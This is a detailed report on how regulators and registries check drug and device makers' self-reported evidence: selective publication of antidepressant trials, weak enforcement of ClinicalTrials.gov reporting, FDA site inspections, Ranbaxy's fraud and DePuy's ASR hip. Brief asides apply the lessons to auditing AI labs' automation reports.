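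A company can choose which patients its results cover both before and after a trial. Beforehand, it can enrol younger, healthier patients, who are less likely to suffer side effects, and then sell the drug to everyone. Afterwards, it can analyse only those who kept taking the drug, as Merck did for deaths in its Alzheimer's trials, or emphasise a subgroup with a good result.

Finally, a company can choose which studies to publish. This choice is the hardest for readers to detect, because even when all the published trials of a drug are accurate and complete, readers can't tell from them how many others the company ran.

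### The antidepressant trials that journals never saw

Turner and colleagues (2008) counted the unpublished trials of 12 antidepressants. A company that wants to use a trial to win FDA approval has to register it with the agency beforehand, so the FDA's files include trials that never appeared in a journal. The agency's reviewers also judge each trial by the outcome the company named in advance. Turner and colleagues compared the reviewers' verdicts on 74 trials with what journals had published.

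| What happened to the trial | Positive, according to the FDA | Negative or questionable, according to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Published in agreement with the FDA's verdict | 37 | 3 |
| Published as though it were positive | n/a | 11 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| **Total** | **38** | **36** |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. A psychiatrist who read every published trial would have thought that antidepressants almost always beat a placebo, when they did so in only about half the trials.

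When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials, including the unpublished ones, each drug still did better than a placebo. But the journals exaggerated how well the drugs worked, and by different amounts. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the effect was smaller in the FDA's data than in the published data, by 41% for nefazodone and 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac). The journals had therefore overstated nefazodone's effect by about 70%, and anyone comparing the two drugs in the literature would have rated it too favorably against fluoxetine.

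Fluoxetine's 10% also shows that publishing every trial is not enough. All of the drug's trials were published, but some articles reported their analyses selectively.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* later added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to Turner's 74. The FDA considered 52 of the combined trials negative or questionable, and 25 of those reached a journal. In ten of the 25, the authors turned a negative result positive by omitting an unfavourable outcome or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five had abstracts that described the treatment as effective despite the result. That left ten of the 52 with abstracts that plainly reported that the trial had failed.

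Selective publication has become less common but has not stopped. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs, half of them positive according to the FDA. Journals had published all 15 positive trials. They had also published 7 of the 15 negative ones accurately, compared with 3 of 36 in the original study. The other eight were unpublished or misreported.

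### Perhaps companies test better drugs

Manufacturers might get more positive results because they choose their trials well. A large trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a company will usually pay for one only if earlier studies suggest that the drug works. Academic researchers may be freer to test drugs that are less likely to work. If so, sponsored trials would succeed more often even if every sponsor were honest.

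This argument probably explains part of the gap that Lundh and colleagues found. It may also explain part of a result in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Among the most cited trials with industry funding, 92% of those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. The partly independent trials may have been less biased, or they may have addressed questions whose answers were less certain. Trials with positive results are also more likely to be among the most cited.

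However, the argument cannot explain the antidepressant results, because the FDA and the journals were describing the same trials. Even if the companies had chosen wisely what to test, 11 failed trials should not have been published as successes. The argument also cannot easily explain the statin trials, in which results tended to favour the funder's drug. If company A's trials show that its statin beats company B's, and company B's trials show the reverse, the two companies cannot both have the better drug.

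Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones. This is another sign that judgement about which drugs to test is not the whole explanation. Choosing promising drugs should lead to better results, but it does not explain conclusions that the results do not support.

### Registering trials before the results are known

Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials only because the FDA had a list of what companies had planned. Public registration gives everyone such a list. Before or soon after a trial starts, the sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) publishes the treatments it will compare, the kinds of patients it will study and the main outcome it will measure. Later it posts the results in the same place, even if no journal publishes them.

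The United States launched its public trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Registration became much harder to avoid in 2005, when a group of leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes. The editors had no legal authority to require registration, but sponsors wanted to publish in their journals.

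In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register clinical trials and post their results. Regulators took almost ten years to write the detailed rules, which took effect in January 2017. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers last measure the main outcome. The law covers most trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest safety trials of drugs or small feasibility studies of devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the roughly 500,000 studies on the registry fall outside these requirements.

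After the law, companies disclosed much more about the trials they used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that the share of these trials with results on the registry rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result were unpublished or published misleadingly, compared with 1 of 6 afterwards. But with only six trials, there would have been about an 8% chance that all were published even if companies had kept leaving a third of such trials unpublished. These companies also had unusually strong reasons to comply, because the FDA was reviewing the same trials.

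Registration makes some choices harder to hide than others. If a company registers one main outcome and publishes another, anyone can spot the switch. If Merck had publicly registered two different cutoff dates for VIGOR, someone could have asked why before anybody knew about the heart attacks. But a company can still register a trial with a weak comparator, run it as planned and publish every result. Among the most cited industry-funded trials, those with a full protocol available favoured the sponsor about as often (90%) as those without one (84%).

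Someone also has to compare the registered plan with what the company reports. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) checked large late-stage trials in leading journals and found that 74% had at least one discrepancy between the results on the registry and in the article. Many of these discrepancies may have been trivial, but the journals' editors and reviewers had either missed them or let them through.

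### A legal duty with no fines

The first results under the new rules were due in January 2018. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019.

| Results posted | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the one-year deadline | 1,722 | 40.9% |
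| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36.2% |

More than half of the trials had therefore broken the law, and the share that complied had not improved since July 2018.

DeVito and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, drug and device companies had about three times the odds of reporting trial results on time as universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate, with 31% reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials reported on time far more often than those with few, probably because they had staff whose job was to meet the deadlines. However, once a trial was overdue, its results were more likely to stay missing if a company had sponsored it. This would make sense if most companies had good reporting systems and a few trials were late on purpose, though the study could not show why any particular result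 was missing.

DeVito and colleagues could carry out this check from public data because the law makes the sponsor responsible for its registry entry. If an out-of-date entry makes a trial look overdue, the sponsor is in breach even if the trial finished later than the entry suggests. Sponsors therefore have a better incentive than device manufacturers, who can make their lateness harder to measure by leaving a date blank in a report. The registry does have one similar gap, because it withholds as commercially confidential whether a trial belongs to an application for a new drug, and outsiders sometimes need that information to tell whether the law applies.

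The FDA's penalties for sponsors can include a public notice, a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and the loss of federal grants, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. CenterWatch's *FDA Finalizes Enforcement Procedure for ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* adds that the fine can grow by up to $10,000 a day until the sponsor fixes the problem, and that the government can prosecute in some cases. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine.

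The FDA would probably never have collected anything close to $4 billion, because it gives sponsors several chances to comply before fining them. According to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement, the agency sends a private warning called a pre-notice, reviews the trial again and, if it finds a violation, issues a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has 30 days to correct the violation before it risks a fine. Most sponsors would presumably post their results then. But the FDA sends few of these letters, and the chance to comply after receiving one means that a sponsor with something to hide loses very little by waiting.

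As of April 2026, the FDA had issued 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026) in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA's list of those eight notices still showed no fines in July. It records a response letter for six of them, so recipients do seem to answer formal notices, but the FDA sends very few.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to fine offenders and publish its pre-notices. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency began publishing the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

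### The position in 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages, rather than fines, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results and keeping them secret".

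Wicks and Clissold, whose readers include the companies in question, think deliberate suppression is uncommon. In their experience, most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who should post the results, and sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), another law firm's guide, lists similar problems. Lawyers who represent sponsors might be expected to take this view, but it fits the finding that government agencies, which have no share price to protect, did worst. The antidepressant trials suggest that at least some companies suppressed results deliberately, since staff turnover would not explain why 22 negative trials went unpublished but only one positive trial did.

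Even the number of missing results is in dispute. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) contrasts the FDA's estimate that 29.6% of results are missing with the 21.5% reported by a widely used independent tracker. The campaign group blames the law, which it says is so badly written that the FDA has to check each trial's files to establish whether the law applies. If the independent figure comes from the tracker that DeVito and colleagues set up, as seems likely, the missing share has fallen from 36% to 21.5% since 2019 without any fines. Public tracking may be part of the reason, since the tracker's website, now run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science as *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, names every overdue trial and its sponsor.

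TranspariMED had suggested that the FDA send mass messages to sponsors, and expects them to bring in hundreds of missing results because similar reminders worked in Europe. Other advocates are less hopeful. Christopher Morten, the law professor behind the petition, worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the agency to impose fines. As of November, no one had published a count of how many sponsors had responded, and TranspariMED reported that the FDA had still not fined anyone.

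The FDA has at least continued to send letters. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that Duchesnay and Addex had received them in October. The letter to Duchesnay refers to "potential noncompliance", which suggests that it was a pre-notice and that the FDA had not yet made a formal finding.

### Choices a lab could fix in advance

An AI lab could publish a plan for its next automation report before collecting the data. The lab would specify the start and end dates, the staff and agents whose work it will count, the tasks and their weights, and the threshold for saying that AI "leads" a task. It would also explain how it will handle agent sessions with uncertain outcomes and, for acceleration, state the earlier period it will compare against and how it will measure progress. It would list every measurement it intends to publish, so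 that outsiders would notice if an unflattering one were missing.

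## Raw data and site inspections at the FDA

A published plan lets readers see whether a company reported what it promised to measure, but not whether the figures are true. The FDA can check the figures because it requires companies to submit data on each patient in their main trials and can send inspectors to the clinics where doctors first recorded those data.

### From the protocol to the patient-level data

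Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the FDA the trial's protocol, which sets out whom the trial will enrol, what treatment they will receive and what the researchers will measure. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Its reviewers look mainly at the volunteers' safety, but they can also warn a company that its comparator or main outcome will not support approval.

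A company that runs its trial entirely abroad does not have to file this application, according to *Clinical Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The trial must still meet the FDA's standards of good clinical practice, but FDA reviewers might not see its protocol until they receive the results.

When the company applies to sell the drug, it submits datasets that record each patient's assigned treatment, test results and adverse events. Agency statisticians can use these datasets to repeat the company's analyses and to try others.

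Suppose a company reports that 60% of patients improved on its drug and 50% on a placebo. It assigned 500 people to each group but counted only those who finished the trial. In the drug group, 400 finished and 240 improved; in the placebo group, 450 finished and 225 improved. A statistician who counts everyone, and treats dropouts as not having improved, gets 48% for the drug and 45% for the placebo, so the drug's advantage shrinks from ten percentage points to three. With the same data, she could also apply one cutoff date to both benefits and harms, which readers of the VIGOR article could not do.

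But no reanalysis can recover what the clinic never entered. If a doctor noted a stroke in a patient's chart but left it off the trial's forms, the dataset would still look consistent, and only someone who read the chart would find the stroke.

### Choosing and grading the sites

A large trial may take place at hundreds of hospitals and clinics. A doctor called the clinical investigator runs the research at each one. The FDA ranks these doctors on 23 attributes, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug worked at their site, how many patients died or had severe adverse events, and whether anyone has complained. Reviewers then generally choose three to five for inspection.

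The inspector compares the site's records with the data the company submitted. She can check accuracy by tracing a blood pressure reading in the data back to the patient's chart, and completeness by checking that readings in the chart appear in the data. She arrives with a list of the patients in the dataset, so the site cannot easily show her only the well-kept charts. The inspector at EndoVascular Technologies, by contrast, had only the list of complaints that the company gave him.

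An inspection can end in one of three grades. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* gives the results for clinical investigators:

| Grade | Meaning | Inspections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | No significant problems | 484 | 79.5% |
| Voluntary action indicated | Problems that the FDA leaves the site to correct | 110 | 18.1% |
| Official action indicated | Serious problems that warrant action by the FDA, such as a warning letter | 15 | 2.5% |

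Only 9 of 2,836 routine inspections for drug applications between 2017 and 2023 ended in the most serious grade, according to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025). Most inspections that received this grade followed a complaint or a report of possible misconduct. This suggests that tips are a much better guide to serious trouble than the FDA's ranking, although the agency investigates only the tips it finds credible.

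The inspector recommends a grade, but reviewers at the FDA's drug centre decide. GAO found that from 2012 to 2020 they lowered nearly 60% of the recommendations for official action. They sometimes had good reasons: a doctor might later find a document that was missing during the visit, or the protocol might be so vague that it allowed what looked like a violation. But six of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed thought the FDA was not holding some sites to account. Four also said recommending the most serious grade left them less time to write their reports, typically five days instead of 30. This gives an inspector who is unsure a practical reason to choose the milder grade.

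The grades understate how much inspections affect the FDA's decisions, because they concern whether a site broke the rules, and reviewers decide separately whether to trust its data. Reviewers can exclude a site's data and test whether the drug still appears to work without it. According to a preliminary FDA analysis, reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or asking for more information for 21% of the brand-name applications that involved inspections between 2015 and 2019.

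### The share of sites inspected

In 2007 the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The FDA did not know how many sites there were, so HHS OIG estimated the number from a public trial registry. A later report found that the FDA inspected 1.9% of sites in the United States and 0.7% of those abroad in 2008, according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*.

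These percentages are hard to update because the FDA still keeps no full list of trial sites. It told GAO that keeping one would be a poor use of resources, since many doctors take part in only one study. The usual three to five inspections per application would cover about 10% of sites in a 40-site trial and 1% in a 400-site trial. According to the 2024 figures, the FDA completed 609 clinical investigator inspections, up from 437 in 2021 but down from 681 in 2023.

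Such a small sample will usually miss a single dishonest doctor. If one site in 100 has invented patients and an inspector visits four at random, she has a 4% chance of picking it. The FDA's ranking improves the odds if the invented patients look unusual, for example if they all recovered. But one site in 100 will seldom change a trial's overall result. A misleading choice by the company affects the whole trial, and reviewers can look for it in the patient-level data without visiting any sites.

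Like the MHRA's inspections of companies' safety systems, the FDA's visits target likely problems, so their results do not represent all sites.

### Ranbaxy's invented test dates

Inspecting trial sites would not have caught the best-known data fraud of recent decades, because most of it concerned tests that Ranbaxy, then India's largest maker of generic drugs, ran on its own products. To show that a drug keeps its strength on the shelf, a manufacturer stores samples and tests them at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It also ran some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. The results appeared to show that the drug stayed stable as it aged, but Ranbaxy had not tested it at the intervals it reported.

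Dinesh Thakur, a director responsible for research information at Ranbaxy, discovered widespread problems with the company's data. He said he went to the authorities only after managers learned of the problems and "failed to correct" them, according to the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). His lawyer called him the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions.

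Thakur wrote to the FDA in 2005, after leaving the company, and filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2007. The FDA barred about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the United States in 2008 because of manufacturing problems. According to a Reuters story in Business Standard, the agency accused the company in 2009 of falsifying data and test results in drug applications. A court order in 2012 placed further restrictions on the company. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies on 13 May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's first letter.

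Ranbaxy admitted that it had sold adulterated drugs (drugs that did not meet legal manufacturing standards) from two Indian plants, failed to file required reports and made false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) reports that the company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million, hundreds of times what the Dentsply whistleblower could have expected.

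The court unsealed Thakur's lawsuit only on the day of the plea (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*). The public had learned of the FDA's accusations by 2009, but it could not read the fullest allegations against the company for about six years. Sealing a lawsuit gives the government time to investigate before a company can destroy evidence, but patients and doctors must then choose medicines without knowing what the government has heard.

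### Losing the FDA's trust

The FDA's action in 2009 relied on its 1991 Application Integrity Policy. Some generic drug makers had submitted fraudulent data and bribed FDA employees, and investigators kept finding more fraud in the same companies' other applications. The FDA concluded that these discoveries cast doubt on "all data submissions by those applicants", so it could no longer reasonably assume that the data it had not checked were sound.

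Under the policy, the FDA can stop reviewing a company's applications until it determines whether the data are valid. The model letter in the FDA's *AIP Procedures* covers both pending applications and any the company files later. The agency can make an exception when a review is clearly in the interest of public health. It also publishes a list of affected companies.

The FDA can apply the policy to part of a company, as it did with Ranbaxy. It stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from the plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India, but Ranbaxy could still seek approval for drugs made elsewhere. In November 2011 the FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which the company made at another plant.

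A suspension may deter fraud better than a fine because it also puts a company's honest work at risk. Suppose a company has 20 applications pending, each for a drug that would earn $10 million a year. Faking the data for one of them would save $2 million, with a 10% chance of getting caught. If the penalty is a $20 million fine, the expected cost is $2 million, so the fraud breaks even. If the FDA instead stops reviewing all 20 applications for a year, the company loses $200 million, and the expected cost is $20 million. The people working on the other 19 drugs would also have a strong reason to stop a colleague from cheating.

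The FDA could suspend its reviews of the Paonta Sahib applications without a conviction, and it did so four years before the guilty plea. A fine imposed years after the misconduct may fall on different managers and shareholders, and Ranbaxy stressed in 2013 that the conduct was several years old. Restrictions can also outlast a fine. Citeline's *Ranbaxy's $500 Million Settlement Includes Criminal Penalties* noted that the company still faced many operational hurdles under the 2012 court order after it had settled the charges.

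However, there is little evidence that the policy deters anyone. Ranbaxy committed its fraud more than a decade after the FDA adopted the policy. One reason may be that companies didn't know about it. Gibbs (2005), an industry lawyer, called it powerful but "still relatively unknown". The threat is also weak against a company with no new products to submit, and the FDA may hesitate to apply the policy to the only maker of an important medicine.

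### Inspection findings that readers never saw

When FDA reviewers distrust a trial site, they can exclude its data from their own analysis, but the journal article about the trial may still include that data. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, looked for published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems at one or more sites, and checked whether the articles mentioned the problems.

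Seife identified 57 such trials. The most common problem was protocol violations, which inspectors found in 42 trials. They also found falsified or false information in 22 and problems with the reporting of adverse events in 14. Only three of the 78 publications that resulted from the trials mentioned what the inspectors had found.

In one trial, RECORD 4, doctors compared the blood thinner rivaroxaban with an older drug, enoxaparin. Eight of 16 sites had irregularities, according to Prescrire's French-language coverage of Seife's study. By June 2015, six systematic reviews and 86 articles in the Medline database had cited the trial's 2009 paper in *The Lancet*. Through those reviews, the doubtful data could influence readers who had never read the original paper.

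These 57 trials do not show how common misconduct is, because Seife looked for trials with serious findings. Not all 57 results were wrong. If a trial had 100 sites and a doctor falsified records at one, excluding that site might barely change the result. But a reader who did not know about the falsification had no reason to ask for an analysis without the site. The FDA could make a sound decision about the drug while doctors, who had only the article, relied on data that the agency had rejected.

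The authors had no formal duty to disclose an inspector's findings, and the FDA had no systematic way to tell other scientists about them. Seife argued that journals should require authors to disclose the findings. The FDA now publishes most inspection grades in a searchable online database, but each entry is for an inspected site or person, which makes it hard to connect to the published results it affects. A doctor reading an article about a trial with 200 sites would have to know which names to look up and whether each inspection concerned that trial.

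### Foreign trials, staffing and fees

The FDA inspects foreign sites less often than their share of the research would suggest. In a subset of brand-name applications that GAO examined, about two-thirds of the clinical investigators worked abroad, yet 72% of the FDA's clinical research inspections between 2012 and early 2023 took place in the United States. FDA officials said that American sites better reflect how American patients would use a drug, and that inspecting them takes less time and money. Both reasons are sensible, but the pattern could give a company that wanted to avoid inspection a reason to run its trials abroad.

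The rules are also weaker for many generic drugs. To win approval, the maker of a generic usually has to show that the body absorbs it in the same way as the original drug. Half of the FDA's inspections of these absorption studies took place abroad, often in India. GAO found that for most studies of generics, the regulations did not specifically require researchers to follow the protocol or keep their records. An inspector who found that a laboratory had thrown away its data might therefore be unable to cite it for a violation, though the FDA could still refuse to rely on the study. By early 2024, the FDA had postponed its planned revision of the rules five times.

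Staff shortages limit FDA inspections everywhere. The agency had only about 100 inspectors for clinical research when GAO studied the programme, and 18% of the posts were vacant in 2022. Inspectors complained of low pay and constant travel. New inspectors could need up to a year of training before working alone. During the pandemic, the FDA replaced some visits with remote checks, in which a site sends documents or answers questions by video. Some inspectors disliked these checks because sites had time to edit or create records before sending them.

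Drug companies pay part of the cost of this work through user fees, which the FDA charges when they apply for approval. Congress authorised the fees for brand-name drugs in 1992 and for generics in 2012. Companies pay whether or not the FDA approves their drugs, but the industry has some indirect influence because it negotiates the FDA's performance goals with the agency every five years. In return for the fees, the FDA promises to finish a standard review, including any inspections, within ten months.

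Because of this, when the agency is short of staff, it gives priority to inspections that could delay an approval decision and puts off visits to the ethics boards that oversee ongoing trials. GAO estimated that 77% of clinical research inspections supported an application, which generally means that the trial was already over. By then, an inspector who finds that a doctor endangered patients can protect the drug's future users but not the people in the trial.

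The fees also protect some inspections from lapses in government funding. Slides by Miller (2025), the FDA's head of inspections, show that the agency continued some inspections paid for by fees when Congress failed to pass a budget in October 2025. A regulator that depends wholly on annual government funding might have had to stop more of its checks. However, the FDA's arrangement gives the industry a say in how much time reviewers have.

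### Fewer warnings before foreign inspections

The FDA normally gives notice of routine inspections of trial sites, but not of inspections that follow a complaint. It gives notice mainly so that the right staff and records will be available, as agency official Sweeney (2025) explained in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*. Inspectors going abroad also need visas and travel arrangements. Before 2025, foreign factories could get up to 12 weeks' warning, while American factories received most of the surprise visits, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Twelve weeks gives a factory enough time to clean up and to rewrite its records.

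The FDA had been testing surprise inspections in India since 2022 and in China since 2023, and in May 2025 it announced that it would use them more widely. It also planned to clarify when its inspectors must refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect (Daily Intake, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, 2025).

FDA (2026) reported in August that the unannounced share of its inspections in India had risen from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% so far in fiscal year 2026. In China, it had risen from 19% to 61%. These figures do not show whether surprise visits uncover more problems. Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* reports that foreign plants already had more than twice as many serious deficiencies as American ones when they knew an inspector was coming, so inspectors were finding problems even with advance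 notice.

The new policy applies to factories, so it would have been useful against Ranbaxy but does little about a dishonest doctor in a clinical trial. Surprise inspections also cannot make up for infrequent ones. RAPS reported that Sweeney acknowledged the FDA could no longer routinely inspect plants every two years because it was concentrating on the riskiest ones. And when the agency requests records remotely, a company may refuse. The FDA recently sent warning letters to two Chinese ingredient makers for doing so, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

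In an AI lab, the source records would include the agents' full logs, the code's change history, the schedules of computing jobs and, for an index like Anthropic's, each task rating and the messages it was based on. An outsider with only the ratings could recalculate the index with a different cutoff, but would need the logs and messages to find work the lab had left out.

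## Hip implants and the registries that manufacturers do not control

FDA inspectors check a drug company's figures against records that the company keeps or pays doctors to keep. A joint registry instead gets its information from hospitals, so a manufacturer cannot withhold or delay reports of failed hips. In 2007 the Australian registry identified a problem with the ASR, a metal hip from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. DePuy went on selling it in other countries until August 2010.

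### How a registry calculates a revision rate

When a surgeon replaces a hip, the hospital tells the registry who the patient is, when the operation took place and which model of each part the surgeon used. If a surgeon later removes or replaces any of those parts (a revision), the hospital that does the revision reports it too, and the registry matches it to the first operation. The registry can do this even if the second hospital is in another city and nobody there suspects the implant or complains about it.

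A registry includes hip implants that work as well as those that fail, so it shows how many devices are in use. MAUDE lacks that number because it collects only reports of problems.

Simply dividing revisions by implants would make a new model look too safe, because many of the hips would have had little time to fail. Registries instead work out the risk for each year after surgery, using the hips they have been able to follow that long. Suppose surgeons have implanted 1,000 hips of a new model, many of them recently:

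| Year after surgery | Hips followed through that year | Revisions | Risk in that year | Revised so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2.0% |
| Second | 600 | 24 | 4% | 5.9% |
| Third | 300 | 15 | 5% | 10.6% |

The last column comes from multiplying the shares of hips that survived each year. After three years the product is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 89.4%, so 10.6% have needed revision. Dividing all 59 revisions by 1,000 implants would give only 5.9%. Multiplying the yearly shares assumes that the newest hips will fail at the same rate as the older ones, which could be wrong if surgeons get better with practice.

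A revision is hard to dispute, but it is a crude measure of harm. A patient in constant pain who has not had another operation counts as a success. Publicity can also raise the revision rate, because surgeons who hear of a problem examine their patients and operate on some they might otherwise have left alone.

### The warnings from Australia

*Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for *The BMJ*, traced the history of DePuy's ASR hip implant. DePuy introduced it in Europe in 2003, when European rules did not require companies to test such implants in patients first. One version replaced the whole hip joint, and the other, a resurfacing, capped the top of the thighbone instead of removing it. In both, a metal head moved against a metal cup, and the wear released metal debris that destroyed the surrounding muscle and bone in some patients.

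The Australian registry first published concerns about the ASR resurfacing implant in 2006 and classed it as an outlier the next year. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011), by the registry's director, defines an outlier as an implant with a revision rate more than twice that of all other resurfacing implants combined, by a statistically significant margin. Surgeons expect to revise about 1% of hips a year, but they had revised 5.2% of ASR resurfacings within two years. The confidence interval ran from 3.5% to 7.6%, which suggests only about 25 revisions. The registry could detect the problem from so few failures because it also knew how many hips had not failed.

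The regulator was much slower. According to *High revision rates*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's report, the registry told the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) about the outlier in September 2007. Johnson & Johnson met the TGA that month and proposed extra training for surgeons. In February 2008 the TGA asked the registry to send its data again, and the TGA's expert group did not review them until May. In September 2008 the registry warned that the total hip replacement was failing too, but the expert group did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009. One patient who gave evidence to the committee had received an ASR resurfacing in November 2008.

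Surgeons responded sooner. By May 2008 the company was reporting that sales of the resurfacing version had fallen sharply since it began requiring the training. Graves credits the registry with greatly reducing the use of both versions in Australia before DePuy withdrew them there in December 2009.

DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide on 24 August 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. It attributed the recall to new, unpublished data from the registry for England and Wales showing that 12% of resurfacings and 13% of total replacements had needed revision within five years. DePuy said these figures did not match what it had seen before. But the registry's 2009 report had already shown a 7.5% revision rate for the resurfacing version after three years. At the same pace, the rate would reach 12.5% after five, so the 12% figure should not have been much of a surprise.

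The manufacturer's reports would have been a poor substitute for the registry. Johnson & Johnson eventually sent the TGA 401 adverse event reports about the ASR, but only 69 of them arrived before the implant was withdrawn in Australia. About 5,500 Australians had received it, so treating those 69 reports as the full count of failures would have given a failure rate of about 1.3%, which is ordinary for a hip implant.

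### What DePuy knew from its own data

DePuy had also seen signs of trouble in its own research. The FDA had required a clinical trial before it would approve the resurfacing version, and 4.9% of the patients who received it had fractures within two years. According to Cohen, surgeons experienced in the technique should see fractures in no more than 1% of patients a year. DePuy withdrew the application in 2009, and the FDA never approved that version.

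In 2007 a DePuy engineer presented two-year results in which 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised levels of metal in their blood. That year Tony Nargol, an English surgeon who had taken part in the trial, told the company he was finding destroyed tissue around some of his patients' implants. In an internal email, a manager attributed the complications to surgical technique and hoped to make sure the data from Nargol's hospital would support that conclusion.

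DePuy's main response to the Australian registry was also to blame surgeons' technique. The company circulated a paper in which one of the ASR's designers argued that the Australian figures did not allow for surgeons' inexperience and were almost double those of the surgeons who had designed the implant. This hypothesis was reasonable at first, since resurfacing is difficult, and in 2007 the TGA's own experts thought it might explain the failures. But the registry tested it with its data on every surgeon and found that those who did many of these operations had the same failure rate as those who did few. DePuy's engineer also had evidence against the hypothesis. The design surgeons had performed the operations in the 2007 study, and many of their patients still had high levels of metal in their blood. Even if the designers did get better results, most patients would have other surgeons.

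Before the recall, DePuy had decided to phase out the ASR by the end of 2010 for what it called commercial reasons. It told Cohen that the revision rate was similar to that of other large metal-on-metal hips. The comparison was favourable because some of those hips were also doing badly, and according to Graves the ASR did even worse than they did. When the Senate committee asked Johnson & Johnson when it had first learned of the high revision rate, the company cited the registry's mild 2006 report and the British data of 2010, an answer the committee called "decidedly opaque".

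A registry cannot decide on its own whether an implant should stay on sale. By 2011 the Australian registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates, and only 15 had left the market. Some of the others may have had high rates for a good reason, such as use in unusually difficult cases. Still, DePuy could dispute what the revisions meant but could not keep them out of the count. Implant companies pay for the registry through a government levy, but they do not run it.

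### Sentinel

Few products have their own registry. For drugs, the FDA can instead search records that insurers and hospitals already keep. The 2007 law that required companies to post trial results also required the agency to build an active surveillance system that would cover 25 million patients by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. The FDA began with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel and launched the full Sentinel system in 2016.

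In Sentinel, each insurer or health system keeps its own patient records and converts them into a common format. To compare two drugs, the FDA's coordinating centre sends every organisation the same program, which finds the patients who started each drug and counts how many later went to hospital with, say, a serious bleed. If one organisation finds 20 bleeds among 10,000 patients and another finds 5 among 5,000, they send back only those totals, and the centre combines them into 25 among 15,000.

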